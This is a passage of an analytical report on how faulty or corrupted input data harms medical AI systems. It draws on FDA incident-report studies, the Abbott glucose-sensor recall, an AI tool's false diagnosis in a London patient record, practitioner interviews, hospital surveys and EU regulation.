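The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney analysed 266 reports about AI devices, received between 2015 and October 2021. They found that 82% of the events involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed (Macquarie University, *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*).

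It is easy to read this as evidence that bad data causes four out of five AI failures. The breakdown doesn't support that reading:

| Main problem | Reports | Share of all 266 |
|---|---|---|
| The device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| The device captured data with errors | 15 | 6% |
| A fault inside the device, usually in an algorithm | 28 | 11% |
| A user chose wrong settings or made a similar mistake | 11 | 4% |
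| Somebody used the device against its instructions | 7 | 3% |

The first two rows make up the 82%. Most reports in the first row describe mechanical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved without a command, a broken part, overheating, or a scan that stopped halfway. The operator can see that there is no image, so these failures are not silent. The harm was usually visible too. Of the 43 reports of actual harm, 23 concerned extra exposure to X-rays, for example from a repeated scan.

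One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Even if all 184 concerned data capture, so did at least 34 of the other 82 (41%). Data capture problems were therefore common in other products too, though they may have been much less dominant there than the overall figure of 82% suggests.

The 15 reports of erroneous data included images with artefacts or missing edges, barely visible lesions, and blood-oxygen readings that seemed too high. These faults arose while the device was collecting its own data. Only a few of the 266 reports are similar to the upstream problems in a hospital pipeline. One describes trouble importing CT scans from another hospital system into radiotherapy planning software. In another, somebody had defined a calibration curve on the wrong density scale, and seven patients received more radiation than intended. That error resembles the lactate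 example, in which a model read a number on the wrong scale.

The researchers also excluded devices that contain no AI but supply data to a separate AI program, such as CT scanners and glucose meters. This was sensible for a study of AI devices, but it removed many of the data sources that matter most here. If a faulty glucose meter sent wrong readings to another company's dosing software, a report about the meter would not have counted. The 82% is therefore almost no evidence of whether harm from corrupted upstream data is common or rare. The nearest figure is the 6% with erroneous data, which is a share of reported events rather than of failures.

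### Reports without a place, a date or a cause

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 about devices that the FDA had cleared through its 510(k) route, which relies on similarity to a product already on the market. A machine that identifies microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports. The Macquarie researchers had excluded glucose meters because they found no evidence of AI in them. What researchers find about "AI incidents" therefore depends heavily on which list of AI devices they use.

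The reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% did not state the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, the shares missing these details were 90%, 22% and 13%. Without the place and time, an investigator cannot trace a fault upstream of the device. A report that a sepsis score was too high on 3 March at a named hospital, for example, could lead one to a laboratory that changed its units on 2 March.

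Some of the categories are also misleading. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter whose relatives had contacted the company, and neither report linked the death to the device. One report classified as a malfunction of the meter involved an expired cartridge of test strips, so anyone who counted only the category would have blamed the device for a problem with the input.

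Incident reports may not reveal an AI fault at all. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and found that 108 (25%) might have involved the AI, while 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. The share that did involve the AI could therefore be anything up to about 60%. Even when the AI is known to be involved, a reader still has to work out whether the model was wrong or had received the wrong data.

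Regulatory databases outside the US are little more help. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed databases from 20 regulators around the world. Most did not mark which devices contained AI, and many allowed searches only by details such as product or company name. Approvals, incidents and recalls were usually in separate databases, and some regulators published no incident data. The researchers tried to sort reports automatically with language-processing software, but it was not accurate enough.

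Recall records have a similar gap. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. A bad algorithm and a bad input can both produce a diagnostic error, so the category doesn't separate them. A lack of reported adverse events also doesn't show that a device is safe. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, all 489 adverse events came from 36 products, about 5% of those studied. The others may have worked well, had few users, or failed in ways that nobody reported.

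### Glucose sensors that read too low

Abbott's 2025 recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors shows how a fault in one factory can reach software made by other companies. The sensors attach to the skin and send glucose readings to a phone or a handheld reader. According to Tandem Diabetes' *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus Sensor Readings on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump*, the Libre 3 Plus also sends a value every minute to Tandem's pump, whose software predicts the wearer's glucose and adjusts the insulin every five minutes. Whether or not that software counts as AI, it is a predictive model acting on another company's data.

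In November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some sensors gave falsely low readings and traced the problem to one of its production lines. The line had made about 3 million of the sensors in the US, and Abbott estimated that around half had already expired or been used.

A person who sees a falsely low glucose reading may eat sugar or skip an insulin dose, and glucose that is already too high then rises further. Automatic dosing can lead to the same error without a human decision. *Sensor FAQs*, a guide for users of such a system, explains that when a sensor reads too low, the algorithm reduces or stops the insulin. This can lead to high glucose and a build-up of ketones, acids the body produces when it has too little insulin.

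Low glucose is common in people who take insulin, so a range check would accept most of the false readings. Wearers can't correct the sensor either. Tandem Diabetes' *Calibrating Your FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus Sensor* (2025) states that the factory calibrates the sensor and that anyone who doubts a reading should do a separate blood test. Abbott gave similar advice for readings that don't match a person's symptoms or expectations. But wearers will do the test only if they doubt a reading, and mildly raised glucose may cause no symptoms. Abbott was much better placed to catch the fault because it could compare sensors from different production lines.

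Abbott's two public accounts of the discovery differ. The announcement credits internal testing, whereas *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION*, a notice to customers, says the company learned of the problem from users who reported false low readings. Both can be true if the complaints prompted the tests, in which case the first effective check was by a patient using a finger-prick meter.

By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class the following month. Abbott's earlier count of events "potentially associated" with the fault included 57 severe events and no deaths in the US. If 1.5 million of the affected US sensors had been in use, those 57 reports amount to about one per 26,000 sensors. The true rate could be higher, since people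 with diabetes often have high glucose for other reasons and may not suspect the sensor.

Abbott accepted that its manufacturing had caused the fault, said it had fixed the problem, and replaced affected sensors for free. The published totals do not separate people who acted on a reading themselves from those whose pumps adjusted the dose automatically. The case is therefore strong evidence that a corrupted data source can harm many people and that this one could feed directly into automatic dosing, but not that automatic dosing caused any of the injuries.

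In September 2024, the FDA announced a recall of other Libre 3 sensors that could read too high, with two reported injuries (American College of Physicians [ACP], 2024). A pump that used those readings could deliver too much insulin, which can cause dangerously low glucose within hours.

### A false diagnosis in a London patient's record

AI can also create the bad data that the next system receives. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a London man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diabetes diagnosis and looked through his record with him.

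They found a summary by Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to general practices for processing incoming letters. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time of the entry, but the summary did not mention it. The summary described chest pain and probable heart disease, gave a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines with doses. It gave the sender as "Health Hospital" at "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

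The practice required a member of staff to review each summary before it entered the record, and the reviewer did notice the mistake. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the health service, the reviewer was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The false diagnosis went into the record and presumably led to the screening invitation. To the screening programme, it was an ordinary entry from a general practice.

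Simple automatic checks might have stopped the summary earlier. The hospital, city and postcode did not exist, so a lookup against a list of real hospitals would have rejected the entry. A rule could have flagged a diabetes diagnosis that had no matching blood result or prescription. The screen could also have prevented the reviewer from saving the old version once a corrected one existed.

It is still unclear where the false text came from. The address looks like a placeholder from a sample letter, so the tool may have processed a test document, which would be an upstream fault. The model may instead have invented everything, which would be a model fault and need a different repair.

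Noble described the event as a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that the tool only suggests codes and summaries to a human reviewer. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. Another health service employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The employee's explanation seems better. The reviewer made the last mistake, but somebody who has to correct invented diagnoses all day will sooner or later save the wrong file. The harm here was brief worry and a wasted appointment, but if the nurse had not asked, a later doctor or another AI tool might have relied on the false diagnosis of heart disease.

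### Why silent failures rarely become reports

In each of these cases, somebody had to notice the fault, connect it with a device or program, and tell an organisation that could investigate. Silent faults tend to go unreported because nobody notices them. Suppose a hospital group has 100 obvious faults and 100 silent ones in a year. Staff notice 80 of the obvious faults and 5 of the silent ones, and report a fifth of each. The database receives 16 reports of obvious faults and one of a silent fault, although the two kinds were equally common. These numbers are invented, but the Brigham faults and the mammography reports both fit the pattern.

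Even people who notice a problem often don't report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a medical device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The two figures come from partly different sets of surveys, whose results varied widely, so the gap is only approximate. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons that include failing to connect the event with a device and not knowing how to report it. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, also blames complicated reporting systems and workplaces where staff do not feel safe speaking up, according to TechTarget.

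At the Brigham, users often knew about a malfunction while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers did not. Babic and colleagues describe how this could happen with AI. If doctors in an emergency department find a tool unhelpful, they may stop looking at it. Because the tool has not broken, nobody files a report, and people outside the department don't learn that it has failed.

The definition of a reportable event excludes other problems. Manufacturers must report a malfunction to the FDA if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. In the lactate example every component met its specification, so each organisation could reasonably conclude that its product had not malfunctioned. A single wrong prediction is also often not evidence of a fault. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the model may still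 be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that the error becomes clear only in a group, for instance if the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. A system that collects reports one patient at a time cannot record that finding.

Manufacturers also write most of the reports. They filed 241 of the 266 in the Macquarie analysis, and hospitals and other facilities filed 11. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts healthcare facilities' share of reports in the whole US database at about 0.5%. A manufacturer can examine its own device, but it usually can't inspect the laboratory interface or code table that supplied the data, as the hospital can.

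Incidents caused by planted documents are even less likely to appear in these databases. A general-purpose assistant that answers from web pages may not be a registered medical device, and if it isn't, the duty to report does not apply. A doctor who was told the wrong dose by such an assistant would probably assume the model had invented it, unless somebody checked which page it had retrieved.

### ECRI's reporting scheme for AI errors

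ECRI has run a free, confidential service for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it added a way to report problems with AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). ECRI invites clinicians and healthcare organisations to report any suspected AI errors, incorrect outputs or unsafe behaviour, including those caught before they reached a patient.

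This removes several of the obstacles. A nurse does not have to decide whether a device malfunctioned or whether the harm was serious enough to report to the FDA. The scheme covers software that may never appear in a device database, such as chatbots and tools that write consultation notes. It also accepts near misses. These are especially useful for upstream faults because a person who catches a wrong value has usually compared it with something and can say what the right value was.

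ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate every report and tell the sender what they found. When they identify a hazard, they warn manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators. An outside investigator could, in principle, connect reports from hospitals that share a laboratory or a software vendor, which none of those hospitals could do alone. How well this works for data faults will depend on what the hospital kept. An investigator can look for the step where the data went wrong if the hospital kept the values the model received, their sources and the time of the prediction, but a screenshot of a strange score is much less useful.

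The scheme is voluntary and won't produce a failure rate, since ECRI does not know how often hospitals use each tool. It also relies on somebody suspecting an error. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong output.

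## Interviews and surveys on who checks the data

Interviews and surveys can show how people divide the day-to-day work of checking data and why some of it never gets done. The answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, and researchers usually cannot inspect the systems described.

### Data cascades

The founding study is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), in which a team at Google interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. Of the interviewees, 23 were in India, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa.

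The researchers use the term data cascade for a chain of events in which a data problem causes more problems later, leaving the team with a growing backlog of repairs. For example, developers trained models on clean images to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use on images with small specks of dust.

Of the 53 interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. Cascades typically began early in a project, often during data collection, but became visible only when the team evaluated or deployed the model. Some took two to three years to appear. The researchers identified four triggers:

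| Trigger | Share of interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world interferes with the data | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations |
| Developers know too little about the field | 43.4% | A model predicts where poachers will strike, but its data lacks most past attacks |
| Developers and data collectors have different incentives | 32.1% | Field staff forget to reset a GPS app, which then records every hour instead of every five minutes |
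| Organisations do not document the data they share | 20.8% | A medical robotics team loses four months of data after collaborators change its format |

A moved camera or an undocumented format change corrupts upstream data. The poaching example is a different problem, because a dataset can omit what matters most even when every record in it is correct.

The 92% is a share of people, not of projects or datasets. If one project in three had a cascade, someone who had worked on six projects would have about a 91% chance of having seen at least one. The definition of a cascade is also broad, covering consequences from wasted effort to harm to the people a system was meant to help. The researchers found interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts, so the percentages can't be generalized to all AI developers.

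### Why people neglect data work

Interviewees said that building models led to publications and better jobs, but managers could not easily track improvements to data and rarely rewarded them. Clients were reluctant to pay for careful data collection. Some clients expected a high accuracy score without asking how the team had reached it, and some developers tuned their models to look good in demonstrations. The interviewees had learned on small, clean datasets in university courses, but 74% had to collect data from scratch.

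The people who record data often have even less reason to take care. One founder in India described a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the records, and who eventually lost the motivation to keep good ones. In another Indian project, doctors stopped 25% to 30% of their recordings before ten minutes, which made those recordings useless for the model, and the developers had to explain why the length mattered. A few interviewees said that field workers had invented data. Paying more did not reliably help, because high payments sometimes led people to collect too many samples, which skewed the data.

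Eight of the 14 interviewees in Africa mentioned conflicting incentives of this kind, but only two of the 16 in the US did, where teams relied more on existing data sources. These conflicts can still arise in a US hospital. In the lactate example, the laboratory gains nothing if a sepsis model at another organisation works well.

Simple measures sometimes helped. One team in India showed its field partners the quality of their data as they entered it, and the quality improved. Because a marine research team had recorded even a lunch break in its notes, it could later explain a fault and save much of a dataset that would have been hard to collect again.

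Almost all the interviewees were developers, founders or academics, so their accounts of why nurses and field workers enter poor data are second-hand. The field workers might have blamed badly designed forms or unrealistic demands instead.

### Data that passes between teams

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports similar problems inside large companies, based on interviews with 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked mainly with data or models, mostly in finance, transport and retail, and four worked in legal and compliance roles at audit firms.

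The practitioners described losing track of data as it passed between teams or organisations. The team that first receives the data often doesn't know which fields matter to the model, so it can't write suitable checks. The team that builds the model knows this but doesn't know what has already been checked. A data science manager said that by the time data arrives, "no one really knows who validated what." A data scientist at a bank estimated that reconstructing one dataset's full history would mean tracking down five teams and seven tools.

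Nobody was responsible for the data along its whole path. At one transport company, the data team and the legal department each thought the other was overseeing certain procedures. An engineer said their team drew diagrams of where its data came from only after something had gone wrong.

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked the narrower question of what teams measure while a model is running. They held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Each group described real incidents, including how the team noticed the fault and found its cause.

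Among faults inside the system, problems with data integrity were the dominant kind, and they came up in six of the seven sessions. Tables were out of date, empty or filled with wrong values. But the teams mostly took measurements at the other end of the pipeline:

| What teams measured | Sessions, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Source data after it arrived | 2 |
| Tables of processed inputs | 3 |
| Inputs as the model received them | 5 |
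| Predictions | 6 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |

This pattern follows from the division of work. Data engineering teams usually own the tables, and machine learning teams own the model, so each measures its own part. A change in the predictions can alert the machine learning team to a fault anywhere upstream, but it doesn't show where the fault is. One financial technology team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the program that imported source data. An e-commerce team noticed that its model had started processing fewer cases, and only then discovered that one of its inputs was arriving empty.

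Teams in two sessions had automatically generated lineage records, which made tracing much faster. Elsewhere, people relied on memory and asking other people. In five sessions, teams depended partly on colleagues to notice implausible results; one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool."

The low number for source data may partly reflect who attended. The participants described themselves as data scientists, machine learning engineers, platform engineers or business staff, and none as data engineers. The data engineering teams may have run checks that the participants didn't know about, but a check helps the machine learning team less if they never learn the result.

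### How far the accounts agree

People working on wildlife protection, medical AI, bank lending and online shopping said that the people who receive data are often the ones who discover its faults, usually from a strange output or a complaint, and that information about how the data was made gets lost when it changes hands. Developers in India and Africa in 2020 and bank employees in the EU in 2025 described similar problems despite having very different resources, so a lack of money or tools cannot be the whole explanation.

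However, the studies share several weaknesses that their agreement doesn't remove. Interviewees can describe only the faults that somebody found. They are also more likely to remember a fault that took two weeks to trace than one that an automatic check stopped in a minute, so interviews probably understate how often routine checks work. Data faults may have dominated the focus groups partly because an empty table is easier to identify as the cause of a problem than a gradual change in customers' behaviour.

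The questions also influenced the answers. Wang and Groth asked for an example of a data quality problem that had created a compliance risk, and presented an invented scenario about a dataset of unclear origin. Their interviewees' concern about unclear origins is therefore unsurprising. In the focus groups, colleagues could correct each other's memories but may also have avoided criticising a manager or another team.

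The samples are too small to estimate rates. Even in a random sample, six sessions out of seven would be compatible with a true share from about 42% to almost 100%, and this sample was not random because the organisations volunteered. The newer work also covers little of the health sector. Only one of Wang and Groth's 14 interviewees worked in health, and none of the focus groups did.

### Who tests predictive models in hospitals

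A small survey for a 2016 paper by Wright and colleagues asked chief medical information officers, who oversee the clinical software at their hospitals, about malfunctions in software that supports clinical decisions. Of those who replied, 93% had seen at least one. That figure does not measure how often malfunctions occurred, and officers who had dealt with one may have been more likely to reply. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis, quotes the 2016 paper's conclusion that existing testing, monitoring and feedback were inadequate to catch malfunctions before they reached users.

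Much larger surveys now ask US hospitals how they test predictive AI. The American Hospital Association sends a questionnaire on information technology to every hospital's chief executive, who passes it to the person who knows most about the subject. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024. The table shows how many of these users had evaluated most or all of their models on local data:

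| Type of evaluation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% |

Other analyses of the same survey give slightly lower figures. Healthcare Dive reports a study that put accuracy testing at 61% in 2023. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts it at 66% for 2024, counting a wider group of users that includes hospitals whose models run outside the record system. Of that group, 32.6% did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models.

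In the data that Chang and colleagues used, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 18% did not know whether it monitored them after launch. Another 82% said their hospital had tested at least a few models for accuracy, and about 3% reported no testing. The respondents were chosen for their knowledge of the hospital's technology, so a nurse or doctor who suspected a fault might also have struggled to find out who was checking.

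### Differences between rich and poor hospitals

Testing varies widely between hospitals. The last two columns of this table cover only hospitals that use predictive AI, and they give the share that evaluated most or all of their models in 2024:

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Monitors after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% |
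| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 61% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 90% | 80% | 63% |
| Uses another record vendor | 50% | 52% | 49% |

Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in a year among hospitals in groups, but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals. Size alone made less difference, with testing at 65% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 74% of the largest. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins and those that had built their own models were more likely to test models locally.

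These characteristics overlap, so the table can't show which of them matters most. A hospital group can employ one team to test a model for all its members, but an independent hospital has to pay for its own team.

### Several people accountable for one model

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 74% did. The most common choices were a committee for predictive AI (66%) and the heads of departments (60%). IT staff came last at 41%, although they often maintain the connections that deliver the data. Another 3% said that none of the listed people or groups was accountable.

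Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check quantitative models. That system works if each group has its own task. The survey did not ask how hospitals divided the tasks, so some hospitals may have the same confusion as the transport company whose data and legal teams each relied on the other. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed systems, found that monitoring was easier to act on when linked to a way of correcting the problem. The studies it covers describe a need for clear ownership and a way to pass problems on.

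The questions on evaluation also did not mention checks on incoming data. A hospital that tested its sepsis model before launch and reviewed it once a year could truthfully report both accuracy testing and monitoring, yet have no check that would detect a laboratory switching lactate to mg/dL between reviews. The percentages are best read as a rough upper limit on how many hospitals watch their data closely, since a hospital that doesn't evaluate its models is unlikely to monitor their inputs.

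The figures may also overstate how much testing hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers adjusted for size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for how seriously a hospital takes AI. If non-responding hospitals tested their models at half the reported rate, the share testing most or all models for accuracy would be about 54% rather than 71%. Respondents also had an obvious reason to describe their own hospital favourably, and nobody checked their answers against test records.

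Hospitals have since adopted much more AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Their study measured adoption rather than testing. Among generative AI users, 85% had at least one tool from a company other than their record vendor, compared with 68% of predictive AI users, so more organisations now handle the data.

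Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation for most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than hospitals that did only one. Careful hospitals may be waiting for better evidence. Hospitals using predictive models from their record vendor were more likely to have adopted generative AI early, which suggests that what the vendor offers influences adoption more than a hospital's ability to test it.

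### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues' claim that only 9% of AI tools have a surveillance plan comes from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. The reviewers read the public summary that the FDA releases after authorising each device. Of these summaries, 62 (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning a study that collects new data once the product is on sale.

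The later wording broadens the claim from prospective studies to surveillance in general, but a manufacturer without such a study may still have a plan to review complaints or track performance. It also describes what manufacturers did, whereas the review counted what the summaries contained.

The second difference matters because the summaries omit a lot. Only 31.6% gave information about the machine learning technique, although every device must use one, and 1.9% linked to a scientific publication about the device's safety and effectiveness. Yet *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered almost the same period, found published results for 39.4% of devices. If the summaries omit surveillance plans as often as they do publications, the share of manufacturers with a plan could be several times 9%.

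The real share could also be low. The review is good evidence that hospitals usually can't learn from the public summary how a manufacturer will monitor its product. It provides less information about models such as sepsis scores, because 77% of the devices were for radiology. A manufacturer's surveillance study might also measure only how often the device is right, without checking whether hospitals send it sound data.

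## What laws, regulators and contracts require

Few laws in the EU or the US mention the data a model receives after it goes live. Most of the relevant laws concern training data, the safety of a finished product, or the accuracy of records about people.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts most of its duties on high-risk systems. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. They also include AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Many medical devices need one, and a commercial sepsis model would normally count as a medical device. Four provisions matter most for corrupted data:

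| Provision | Who holds the duty | Data it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Provider | Training, validation and test data |
| Article 15 | Provider | Errors during use, and attacks on training data or inputs |
| Article 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | Information the provider needs in order to comply |
| Article 26(4) | Deployer | Live inputs, as far as the deployer controls them |

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices.

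One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management. Providers therefore have no official measure of how free of errors their training data must be, or of how robust their models must be.

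Many existing models will stay outside the rules even after 2028. The Act covers a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date, and new copies of the same model are also exempt. If a laboratory changes the unit it reports results in, it alters the data but not the model's design, so the model would remain exempt even though this kind of change makes it unsafe. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030, and these may include models made for public hospitals.

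Medical AI may also get lighter rules. By August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where existing product laws give equal protection, and it can limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply in those areas. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further and move medical devices to a part of Annex I where none of the four provisions applies directly. The July 2026 amendments made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

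### What providers must do about training data and live errors

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to manage its datasets, and this must cover where the data came from and what the provider assumes it measures. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The summary on that page, which has no legal force, omits the words "to the best extent possible".

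A provider that documents its lactate values as mmol/L has stated its assumption, but Article 10 does not require anyone to check that live data still fits it. However, the datasets must reflect the setting where the system will run, so a provider that sells to hospitals using different units should have allowed for each of them.

Article 15 goes further by requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and inconsistencies in its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people or other systems (European Commission, *Article 15*). A change of unit at an outside laboratory seems to fit that description. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that robustness in machine learning often means coping with dataset shift, for example after a hospital upgrades its X-ray machine. Of the four provisions, this one gives the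 provider the clearest duty over live data, but "as resilient as possible" sets no minimum. A provider could argue that a range check was enough, even though that check would accept a lactate of 9.

The same article requires measures against poisoning, where appropriate. It describes data poisoning as an attack on the training dataset. That description does not fit a false document that an attacker plants in a retrieval collection, but such a document may still count as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake, which the article also covers.

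### What deployers must do about data they control

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that deploys an AI system to ensure, to the extent that it controls the input data, that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The text does not mention accuracy. Lactate is relevant to sepsis, and a ward's results represent its patients, so a hospital could argue that it complied even if every lactate value was in the wrong unit.

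The Act also doesn't define control. On a narrow reading, the hospital is not responsible for the values the laboratory's analyser sends, because it doesn't control the analyser. A broader reading would count the hospital's control of the interface and the feature table, which determine what the model receives. The broader reading fits the wording better because "to the extent" allows for partial control. It would make the hospital responsible for losing a value's unit of measurement, but not for a measurement error at the laboratory.

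The instructions for use can make this duty much more precise. Article 13 requires the provider to include specifications for the input data where appropriate, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions. A hospital therefore has a specific task if the instructions require it to check that lactate values arrive in mmol/L, but not if they list only "lactate" as an input.

Deployers must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. The logs would help an investigator only if they contain the values the model received.

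### Whether a data source counts as a supplier

Article 25(4) requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs to comply. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* covers anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process that a high-risk system uses, but does not mention data. The recital that explains it, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, refers to supplies for training, testing and integrating a model. A laboratory that sends results every day could be supplying a service, but the drafters seem to have had developers in mind.

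Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, identifies a practical problem with this rule. A provider can't sign an agreement with a source it doesn't know about, and the source may not know that a high-risk system uses its output. An AI agent may not choose a search engine or other web service until it is running. Such services are often free but seldom open source, so the exemption for open-source tools does not clearly cover them.

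Schnurr recommends that the duty apply only to suppliers with a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then collect information from its own suppliers. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew of that use and had accepted it. He argues that a wider duty would extend rules meant for high-risk AI to ordinary digital services. The research centre that published the paper had support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft. Both companies would benefit from a narrow duty, though Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

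His reading would leave a gap in the lactate example, because the laboratory has a contract with the hospital, which is the deployer, but not with the model's provider. Passing information from supplier to supplier would not help, because the laboratory does not supply anyone who supplies the provider. The result changes if the hospital built the model itself, because the hospital is then the provider and the laboratory is its direct supplier.

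The 2026 amendments added fines for "providers and operators" that breach Article 25(4). The Act defines an operator as a provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor or authorised representative. A laboratory that only sends results is none of these, so it might be possible to fine a provider for failing to get an agreement but not the laboratory that refused to sign one.

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

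The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to live data since 2018. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must keep it accurate for that purpose and take every reasonable step to correct errors. When it corrects a record, it must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

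A result of 9 mg/dL is accurate when it leaves the laboratory but arguably becomes inaccurate in the hospital's feature table, where a 9 without a unit means 9 mmol/L. The GDPR therefore already gives the hospital a duty that the AI Act will impose, less clearly, in 2028. The GDPR does not specify which checks count as reasonable.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products placed on the market on or after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

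The new directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A company can be liable as a manufacturer even if it developed the software only for its own use, so a private hospital that builds a sepsis model could be liable for it.

According to the directive's recitals, information is not a product, so a false sentence in an online guideline would not by itself make its publisher liable. A live data feed may be different, because the directive covers a "related service", a digital service without which a product can't perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of traffic data supplied to a navigation system, and a stream of laboratory results looks similar.

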